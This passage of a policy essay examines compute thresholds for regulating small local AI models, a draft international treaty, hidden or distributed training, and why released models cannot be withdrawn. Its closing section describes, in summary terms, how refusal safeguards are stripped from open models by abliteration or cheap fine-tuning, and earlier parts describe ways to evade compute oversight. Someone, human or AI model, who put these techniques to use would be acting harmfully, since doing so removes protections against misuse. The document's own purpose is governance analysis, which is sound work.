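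The answer probably depends on the kind of harm. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect that large developers could use their better models for defense, especially in cybersecurity. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. If adaptation cannot help, the dangerous level of capability stays fixed, and the case for lowering the threshold is much stronger. But a general training compute threshold cannot fall for biology and stay the same for cybersecurity, because it applies to models that can be used for both.

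### Reasons to raise thresholds

Regulators don't fully know which models are dangerous, so a precautionary threshold covers some that may turn out not to be. Heim and Koessler therefore expect such a threshold to rise as researchers learn more, and they want regulators to review it at least every couple of months.

Another reason to raise the threshold is to limit the cost of regulation. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, so more companies have duties and the regulator has more to check, even though such a model is no more dangerous. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that raising the threshold for this reason means accepting more risk. They also think the AI Act's reference to "increased hardware efficiency" may reflect a misunderstanding, because better hardware does not change how capable a model at a given threshold is.

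Pilz and colleagues give a more strategic reason to concentrate on the largest developers. They measure how much performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute, which depends on both algorithms and hardware. When this improves, more people can afford a given level of performance, which they call the access effect, and everyone can get more performance from their existing budget, which they call the performance effect. In image recognition, for example, the cost of training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. A company that still spent $1,000 could do much better than 93%.

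In the paper's example, a large company, a medium-sized company and an individual keep their budgets constant as training becomes more efficient. The large company is the first to train a model with some new capability. After further efficiency improvements, the medium-sized company can do it too, and eventually so can the individual, but by then the large company's models are far ahead. Dangerous capabilities would reach the three developers in the same order. Overseeing the largest developers would therefore give governments early warning and time to prepare before those capabilities spread.

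This supports a high threshold for finding new dangers, but it does not show that small models are safe. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to reach more and more people, and say that oversight of large developers would deal with the most severe risks "at least for a time". Leading developers can also lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget would barely improve it. If a harmful task has a similar ceiling, a small model that reaches it would be as dangerous as a large one.

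The example also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves, an assumption the paper later relaxes. This does not hold for local models, because somebody with a gaming computer can download a model that Alibaba or Google has already paid to train, without waiting until they can afford to train one. The warning period is then the time until a developer releases a small model with the capability, which has recently been about 6 to 12 months on benchmarks.

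### How many models a threshold covers

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed fixed thresholds through 2028. They estimated the total compute available for AI, growing about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They then divided this share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

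| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 (9–56) |

The figures are median forecasts for all models released up to that date. The number of models crossing each threshold grows every year, so a regulator would need more staff each year to keep up. Some of these models would be outside the EU's rules, for example because their developers offer them only in China.

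A falling threshold would add models much faster. In the 2023 data, 4 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, 19 with more than 10^24 and 54 with more than 10^23. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP would have covered more than 13 times as many models, even if nobody had trained a new one.

The real increase would have been larger, because Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models. The database includes only models that are highly cited, expensive, widely used, the best on some benchmark or historically important. Nearly all the largest models qualify, but many small ones do not. Epoch AI's separate count of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP in mid-2025 is a better guide to how many developers a low threshold would affect. Kumar and Manning did not forecast the number above 10^23 FLOP, so there is no comparable estimate for 2028.

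### Thresholds relative to the largest model

A threshold can also be set relative to the largest existing model instead of at a fixed amount of compute. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could look up the largest model every three months and apply its rules to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Developers would know the threshold before they started training. The median forecast is that such a threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35.

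In 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so this rule would have set the threshold at 5 × 10^24. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate the threshold would pass 10^26 within two years, more than ten times the compute needed to train the largest models that run on gaming computers.

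The EU AI Act already contains a version of this idea, because it judges high-impact capabilities against those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler conclude that the 10^25 threshold should move with the frontier. On this reading, it should have risen since 2024, because the most advanced models have used more and more compute.

A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but it lets unregulated models become more capable without limit. A model that everyone considered dangerous in 2023 could become exempt a few years later just because larger models exist. Kumar and Manning point out that the choice depends partly on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A model's lead over others matters for unfamiliar dangers, but absolute compute seems more relevant to a known danger, such as help with making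 a weapon.

Relative thresholds also work only if regulators know how much training compute the largest model used. Pilz and colleagues noted that leading developers had become reluctant to publish this figure, so the rule would have to require them to report it.

### Diminishing returns and "meek" models

All these policies assume that the largest models stay well ahead of the rest. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they may not. Their "meek" model is trained on a fixed budget of $1,000, while the leading company increases its spending every year.

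They use a simplified equation for prediction error, L, at a given amount of training compute, C:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

As training compute grows, a model's error approaches 1.7 but never falls below it, and each further improvement takes more compute. Better hardware multiplies everyone's compute by 1.4 a year and better algorithms multiply its effect by 2.8, so even a developer with a fixed budget has 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. The leading company also multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year, so its effective compute grows 14 times a year.

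If both start with $1,000, or about 10^20 FLOP, the equation gives the following results.

| Years after the start | Leader's spending compared with the meek developer's | Difference in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 |

The leader's advantage peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader spends vastly more. The last row is only a mathematical illustration, since no company could spend that much. With an older estimate of how quickly error falls as compute increases, the advantage peaks after about ten years.

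The researchers draw a similar conclusion about people who only run models, whose situation is closer to that of local users. Based on falling prices for AI services, they assume that the size of the largest model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold each year. Under this assumption, a user can run the best models much sooner than they could afford to train them. However, these prices are for using somebody else's servers, and the memory of phones and laptops has grown much more slowly.

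The main weakness of the argument is the step from prediction error to capability. A tiny average improvement may come from a few difficult tokens, such as answers to arithmetic problems, that a model can predict only if it has learned a new skill. Small advantages can also decide a contest, such as when one system attacks a network and another defends it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge both problems. They are also unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning, where AI systems can learn skills that human text does not contain.

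The researchers found mixed evidence. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best models on a test of general knowledge. But when the researchers grouped open models by number of parameters instead, the gap looked constant or seemed to grow. Gundlach's later work on algorithmic progress found larger gains for developers with more compute, which also undermines the assumption that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms.

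If the model is right, a relative threshold would work well only for a while. Meek models would approach the leaders' abilities but stay far below a threshold based on the leaders' compute. To cover them, a threshold would have to fall until it included training runs that almost anybody could afford. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson therefore recommend learning how to make powerful models safe while large developers are ahead. After that, governments would need far more monitoring or would have to regulate something else, such as data and algorithms.

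### Small models after three years of each policy

The table below shows the effect of applying each policy for three years, starting from the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. LFM2.5-1.2B took 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The other three models are dense and each trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training takes 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a phone model with 3 billion parameters, 2.6 × 10^24 for a laptop model with 12 billion, and 8.6 × 10^24 for a gaming-computer model with 40 billion.

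| Policy | Threshold after three years | LFM2.5-1.2B | Phone, 3 billion | Laptop, 12 billion | Gaming computer, 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^25 | Below | Below | Below | Below |
| Falling, g = 1.6 | 2.4 × 10^24 | Below | Below | Above | Above |
| Falling, g = 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | Below | Above | Above | Above |
| Falling, g = 10 | 10^22 | Above | Above | Above | Above |
| Falling, g = 60 | 4.6 × 10^19 | Above | Above | Above | Above |
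| Raised tenfold | 10^26 | Below | Below | Below | Below |
| Relative, largest model grows fivefold a year | 1.25 × 10^27 | Below | Below | Below | Below |

Even at the lowest estimate of g, the laptop model would fall into the EU's highest tier. At a g of 60, the threshold would cover a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which a student could now build as a project.

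The table holds the small models constant, but developers have been training them on increasing amounts of data. The gaming-computer model would cross a fixed threshold of 10^25 with 16% more compute. The laptop model's successors would cross it in three years if their training compute grew about 1.6 times each year. A fixed threshold could therefore reach some local models without any change in the law, although phone models would still be far below it.

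A fixed threshold also allows unregulated models to become more capable. If g is 3, a training run of just under 10^25 FLOP three years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 today, which is above California's threshold. Regulators could try to prevent this by counting "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for the quality of its methods. But they would lose two of the main advantages of counting FLOP. Heim and Koessler point out that researchers disagree on how to measure effective compute and that developers can't know the figure before they have trained and tested the model.

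The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP already covers all four models. Lowering it would mostly add smaller and older ones. Raising it tenfold would exempt only the two phone models from the general-purpose duties, while a relative threshold that started at 10^23 FLOP would exempt all four within three years. Changing this threshold would therefore affect small models more immediately than changing the higher one, though the duties it triggers are much lighter.

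A falling threshold is a poor fit for the AI Act's systemic-risk tier, because a phone model trained with 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP is unlikely to match the most advanced models in three years. Lowering the threshold makes more sense in a treaty meant to keep everybody below a fixed level of danger. Even then, the estimates of g are too uncertain for an automatic schedule, so governments would have to test models near the threshold and lower it when they found a danger.

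## Enforcing a low threshold on training

The lowest thresholds come from the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, which some models that run on laptops already exceed, and require approval above 10^22 FLOP, which would cover an up-to-date model that runs on a phone. To enforce these limits, governments would have to find every set of chips that could be used to break them, and lower limits can be broken with smaller sets of more ordinary chips.

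### What the draft treaty would require

The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states, and each could veto decisions by the coalition's technical authority.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance and monitoring |
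| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Keeping connected chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s | Registration, in a monitored facility |

Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to estimate the compute and give the authority access to its code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the training site, and either country could refuse. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The authority could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Liquid AI would have had to follow these rules to train LFM2.5-1.2B.

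Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. They set the ban slightly below the compute of leading models in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to leave room for better algorithms. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP had so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists were unlikely to use that much compute by accident. By monitoring runs between that level and the ban, the authority would learn how capable models of that scale were becoming. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which they cite as a precedent for setting limits below what already exists, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of warships.

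The proposal describes its numbers as best guesses. The head of the authority could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

The authority could also make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, though the examples do not include general-purpose laptop assistants. Developers in the excepted fields could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or expect approval by default for smaller runs.

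People could keep using models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. Scher and colleagues think it is too late to stop people from running these models but still possible to stop anyone from substantially improving them, which is the purpose of the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training.

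### Which small models developers could still train

The following table applies the draft's thresholds to small models, as if their developers were training them after the treaty took effect.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's fine-tune of an 8-billion-parameter model | 4.8 × 10^18 | Free |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 2.0 × 10^23 | Approval |
| Phone model, 3 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 6.5 × 10^23 | Approval |
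| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | Approval |
| Mixture-of-experts model using 3.8 of 35 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 8.2 × 10^23 | Approval |
| Laptop model, 12 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10^24 | Ban |
| Laptop model, 12 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 2.6 × 10^24 | Ban |
| Gaming-computer model, 32 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 6.9 × 10^24 | Ban |

The ban would limit how heavily developers could overtrain laptop models, but it would not eliminate them. A 12-billion-parameter model trained on 13.8 trillion tokens would stay just below 10^24 FLOP. Developers could also use less compute by choosing mixture-of-experts designs.

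Distillation, in which a small model is trained on text generated by a larger one, could reduce the counted compute further. The treaty defines a training run as computation that optimizes a model's parameters, so generating the text apparently would not count. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens of such text would take 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and its developer would not need approval.

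### Thresholds in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify thresholds: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would also limit the combined speed of a group of chips. The table converts these limits from FLOP/s to H100s.

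| Proposal | Training ban above | Training license or monitoring above | Hardware license or monitoring above | Hardware ban above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | Not specified |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s |
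| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s |

Only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would affect today's phone and laptop models. A ban at 10^25 FLOP would narrowly miss the largest models for gaming computers, and the other two bans have thresholds a thousand times higher than the draft treaty's. Even among people who want to ban the most powerful AI, few propose thresholds that would restrict laptop models.

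### Why people can run models at home but not train them

Training a model takes far more operations than using it, so a phone that runs LFM2.5-1.2B could not realistically train it. Gaming cards and data-center chips are much faster, but a small number of them would still take a long time.

Rearranging the hardware-based method of counting compute gives the time it takes to reach a threshold:

time = threshold / (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

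Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, and an RTX 5090 gaming card has a peak speed of about 419 trillion. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at more than 3,000 trillion operations a second, but that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and applies only when the card can skip half of the calculations.

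| Hardware | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 1.5 years | 15 years | 150 years |
| One H100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 16 H100s | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

At 30% utilization with 16-bit arithmetic, each of these training runs would take more than three times as long. Even under the optimistic assumptions, training LFM2.5-1.2B on an RTX 5090 would take 30 years. With 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, it would take a little under five months.

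Training also needs far more memory than running a model, because the computer has to store several extra numbers for each parameter to work out how to adjust it. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with half a byte for running the model at 4 bits. A 12-billion-parameter model that runs on an ordinary laptop would need about 190 GB for training, or the combined memory of six RTX 5090s.

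Fine-tuning is much easier. The hobbyist's run in the table of small models would take about six hours on an RTX 5090, and methods that adjust only a small share of the parameters avoid most of the extra memory that training normally needs. The treaty would not restrict this kind of fine-tuning or ordinary home use.

A large collection of gaming cards could still fall under the rules. Forty RTX 5090s have as much memory as 16 H100s, so a 41st card would put the collection over the limit for unregistered hardware. Forty cards would need two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and nearly four years to reach 10^24.

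The limit of 16 H100s helps enforce the ban on training new models more than the ban on improving existing ones. Someone with 16 unregistered H100s would need two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit on new models, but only 73 days to reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training.

### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks for governments: stopping monitored data centers from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored data centers, and finding hidden chips. They argue that finding hidden chips will be the first task to become impractical as the threshold falls.

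In a monitored data center, inspectors can check what the chips are doing by using cameras, measuring power use and rerunning the developer's calculations. If doubts remain, they can cut the power. These methods work at any threshold, although a lower one makes enforcement more expensive because more people can break the rules.

The tools for less intrusive monitoring are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods and finds that those most needed for checking a treaty are the least mature. These include cryptographic proof of what a training run did and built-in meters that count a chip's operations. The meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Until such tools exist, a treaty would depend on inspectors with physical access.

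New chips are comparatively easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. As a last resort, governments could halt production.

Hidden chips are different because inspectors do not know where to look, and small facilities look like ordinary buildings.

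| Facility | Power use | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or chillers | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 4 months |

A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of large towers beside such a small building would stand out. A program that searches satellite images for data centers found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four of those. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container and uses the same kind of air conditioning as 43% of US commercial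 buildings.

Electricity records have the same weakness. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers use more than 10 megawatts, and inspectors could plausibly visit them all. But an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power. A hidden facility with 100 H100s could therefore break the proposed ban in four months while its electricity use looked much like that of an ordinary business.

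Sales records and whistleblowers could help. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might stay untraced. If the owners of those chips were trying to hide them, even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection. However, the 10,000-chip limit for satellites comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

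Scher and colleagues also expect small clusters to be hard to find. On their schedule, governments register clusters of 10,000 H100s or more on the first day, 1,000 by day 10, 100 by day 100 and 16 only in the second year. They expect governments never to register single chips. The treaty gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, so on this schedule they would miss the deadline for the smallest ones. A cluster of 16 H100s could almost reach 10^24 FLOP before anyone registered it.

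Koopmanschap and Barten cover only specialized AI chips. Gaming cards would make detection even harder, because shops sell them to millions of people who have ordinary reasons to keep them at home.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer might spread a training run over many small facilities to avoid having a large one. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a simulation to test whether this would defeat the proposed rules. In the simulation, a wealthy developer uses the internet to connect many sites, each with at most the computing power of 16 H100s. Rahman used published experiments to estimate how much compute distributed training wastes.

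The simulated developer could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26, all within about two years. The hardware would cost less than $2 million for the lowest threshold and several billion dollars for the highest. At 10^25 FLOP, distributed training would cost about three times as much as training in one place.

The exact figures are uncertain. The largest real training run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and most of the efficiency data come from much smaller models trained across 16 or fewer sites. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and is willing to keep training for up to two years while the risk of discovery grows.

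This extrapolation matters less for small models. The largest real run already used more than twice the compute used to train LFM2.5-1.2B, so a developer could probably train a phone model this way now. The real run did not test whether a developer could keep the training secret.

Rahman rates possible responses by how well they would work against private groups and states, and by how much they would burden everyone else.

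| Response | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

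Rahman recommends combining the first four and rejects the last two. Whistleblower programs could start immediately and are well suited to the problem, because more sites need more staff, any of whom might report the project. The current draft of the treaty includes a memory limit, which would force the developer to use more sites and so also make exposure more likely. Location checks would take longer to introduce because many existing chips cannot support them.

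All four recommended responses are aimed at owners of specialized AI chips. None would make it much easier to detect training on gaming cards in people's homes.

### Restricting research instead of home computers

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms would undermine their treaty. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell by a factor of three each year, the limit for unregistered hardware would have to drop from 16 H100s to one H100 after two and a half years, and to a single RTX 5090 after about four. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and consider it "certainly not morally desirable" to try.

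The treaty would instead restrict research, so that the threshold would not have to fall that far. The restrictions would cover research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The authority would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Member states could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would remain unrestricted.

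These restrictions would probably affect local models more than the compute thresholds would, because small models have improved largely through better training methods and data. Under the treaty, people could keep their existing models and developers could train new ones below 10^24 FLOP, but much of the research that would improve them could be illegal. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the authority might need to restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Laptop makers could then face limits on the chips they design, even though nobody would monitor the laptops.

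Steady progress would give the authority time to react, but a sudden breakthrough might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find an approach that needs far less compute than current methods, and a compute threshold would not catch it.

To enforce the restrictions, the authority would have to keep track of people. It could interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in some organizations. This looks manageable for the roughly 5,000 researchers at leading AI companies, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could make progress on a new approach and would be much harder to find than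 a large project.

Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Restrictions on human researchers would also become far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. Even so, Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months.

The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment of its creation, even if a private person discovered it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. Secrecy would also be less effective for AI, because a bomb requires rare materials as well as knowledge, while someone who learned a better way to train small models could try it on a gaming computer.

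### Objections on cost, liberty and science

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and would hurt industry and financial markets. But they argue that people could keep using existing AI, that companies could still own their chips, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses.

This reply is weaker for small models. The proposed ban would cover a 12-billion-parameter laptop model because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and Scher and colleagues chose to be cautious. They offer little evidence that such a model is dangerous in itself. Ansari cites Puri's warning that lowering thresholds far enough to stop attacks with small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

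Barnett proposes cheaper steps that would let governments restrict training later without doing so now, such as tracking AI chips, building location checks into new ones, and requiring companies to report their models' abilities. Barnett would also limit small buyers' purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing power in large data centers instead. If the limit ever covered gaming cards, fewer people could run capable models at home, even without a ban on training.

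Many people would also object to giving governments so much control over computing. Monitoring chips, training runs and researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues answer that having no treaty would be worse, because as few as one to ten people might then control a superintelligence. They point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear sites. They also suggest safeguards such as shared control and narrow legal powers.

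Existing surveillance shows that further surveillance is feasible, but does not make it acceptable. Ansari argues that better engineering cannot remove the conflict between privacy and verification, and that many countries would resent giving the main chip-producing states this much power. Under the draft treaty, a company in France or India would need approval from both the United States and China to train a phone model.

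Scher and colleagues agree that restricting scientific research is "normally a bad idea". They see no alternative, because AI would keep improving through better algorithms even if nobody used more compute. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow, but admit that these might have to cover a fairly broad range of AI research.

Ansari describes a more basic objection from Mueller, who argues that AI runs on the same networked computing as everything else, so controlling AI would require controlling all networked computing. Scher and colleagues can answer that governments need to monitor only large clusters, as long as small ones cannot produce anything dangerous. That depends on the research restrictions working. If they failed, governments would have to either accept that the threshold no longer prevented dangerous training or start monitoring people's own computers.

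## Controlling models that have already been released

Several people and companies usually stand between the developer of a small model and the phone that runs it, and a law could place duties on any of them. Liquid AI, for example, trained LFM2.5-1.2B and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download AI models. Other users can compress the model or train it further, and upload their own versions. An app developer can put one of these versions into an app, and somebody who installs the app can run the model offline.

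### From the developer to the device

| Step | Whom a law could bind | What they can see | If they refuse or are abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer | Training data and test results, but not how people use their copies | Regulators can impose fines or close the market, but existing copies still work |
| Hosting | Sites such as Hugging Face | Files, accounts and download counts | Users can upload the files to another site |
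| Modification | Whoever compressed or fine-tuned the model, often a volunteer | Their own version and its download count | Someone else can make a similar version |
| App shop or operating system | Companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft | The app, but not necessarily a model it downloads later | Users of most computers and many phones can install software from elsewhere |
| Use | The device's owner | Everything the model does | Authorities would have to search the device |

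Duties on the developer work best before release, when the developer has the only copy of the model and can still test or change it. A foreign developer may ignore these duties. If a Chinese company with no staff or sales in Europe refused to comply with the AI Act, an order to withdraw its model would mainly affect European businesses that use it.

A host knows more than the developer about how a model spreads. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models, Hugging Face publishes each model's author, upload date, number of downloads and descriptive tags. The tags can name the model that a modified version came from, but this information is incomplete. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers 12,360 Hugging Face pages connected with removing models' safeguards. For 777 of them, the researchers could not identify the original model,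 mostly because somebody had renamed a copy and left out its source.

Under the EU AI Act, a site that only stores somebody else's model is not its provider, so it does not have to document the model. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to deal with illegal content, but it is unclear whether a model counts as illegal content if its developer ignored the AI Act. Hosts rely largely on their own rules, which they may apply unevenly. For example, Hugging Face removed several models that imitated Chinese President Xi Jinping singing but kept similar models of President Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

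Modified versions are hard to regulate because there are so many. In January 2026, Hugging Face had 2,688 versions of the leading models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, about the right size for a phone, according to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026). People also modify each other's versions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads on the site go to models at least two modifications away from the original. Most people who make these versions have no duties in the EU, because they use far less than a third of the original training compute.

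App stores can reject or remove apps. This is most effective on iPhones, because most iPhone owners have no other source of apps. But some apps let people choose and download a model after installation, so the store may not have reviewed the model even though it reviewed the app. Once a model is running on a device, only the device's owner knows what it is doing.

### What download counts show

Small models are also the ones people download most. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of the downloads it tracked. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama models had 476 million. Six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters were downloaded 32.9 million times in February 2026 alone.

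These numbers do not measure how many people use the models. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, and automated software tests may request the same small model repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and install it on thousands of computers. Lambert and Brand also point out that people get models from other sites, such as ModelScope in China. A regulator could use the counts to find popular models but not to find the copies.

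### Why withdrawing a model fails

Anyone who has downloaded LFM2.5-1.2B can copy it to a memory stick or send it to a friend at almost no cost, and the copy will keep working even if Liquid AI deletes the original. The recipient does not need an account or an internet connection to run it.

In April 2024, Microsoft released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because the researchers had forgotten a required safety test. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

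A much larger case involved image models that imitate real people. Civitai, a model-sharing site, banned them in 2025 under pressure from payment companies. It had announced the ban in advance, so users had time to save the models. They organized an archive and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

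Hosts could try to block known files automatically by checking each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if even one bit changes. After the company Runway took down its page for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, the software group Comfy-Org uploaded a copy with the same hash, according to the group's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page. A host with a list of banned hashes would recognize that file. But the same page offers a lower-precision version, which has a different hash even though it produces nearly the same images. To recognize every modified version, a host would have to compare the models' parameters or test how each model behaves.

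Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If a developer had shared it with only a few people, authorities might stop it from spreading further, but they would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy. There is also no known reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted all of its own copies, since training leaves copies on many chips. If the model were small enough to run on unmonitored hardware, preventing its use could become impossible.

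Removing a model from popular sites can still make it less convenient to use. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use models without safeguards. Of these, 43% mention Ollama, a program that can download and start a model with one command, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new applications rose as Ollama became easier to use, months before a surge in the number of models. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that many developers choose whatever is easiest to install. A takedown could reduce casual use, but it would do little to stop somebody determined to find a copy.

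### Copies without safeguards

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add filters and watch for misuse, but a local copy has only the safeguards that come with it, and the user can remove them.

One common method of removing a model's refusals, abliteration, is to find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and change the parameters to suppress it. Another is to fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used 100 examples and an hour on one consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly all the unsafe requests it had refused. In another, researchers removed almost all the safeguards from a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200. Neither change seemed to make the models much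 less capable.

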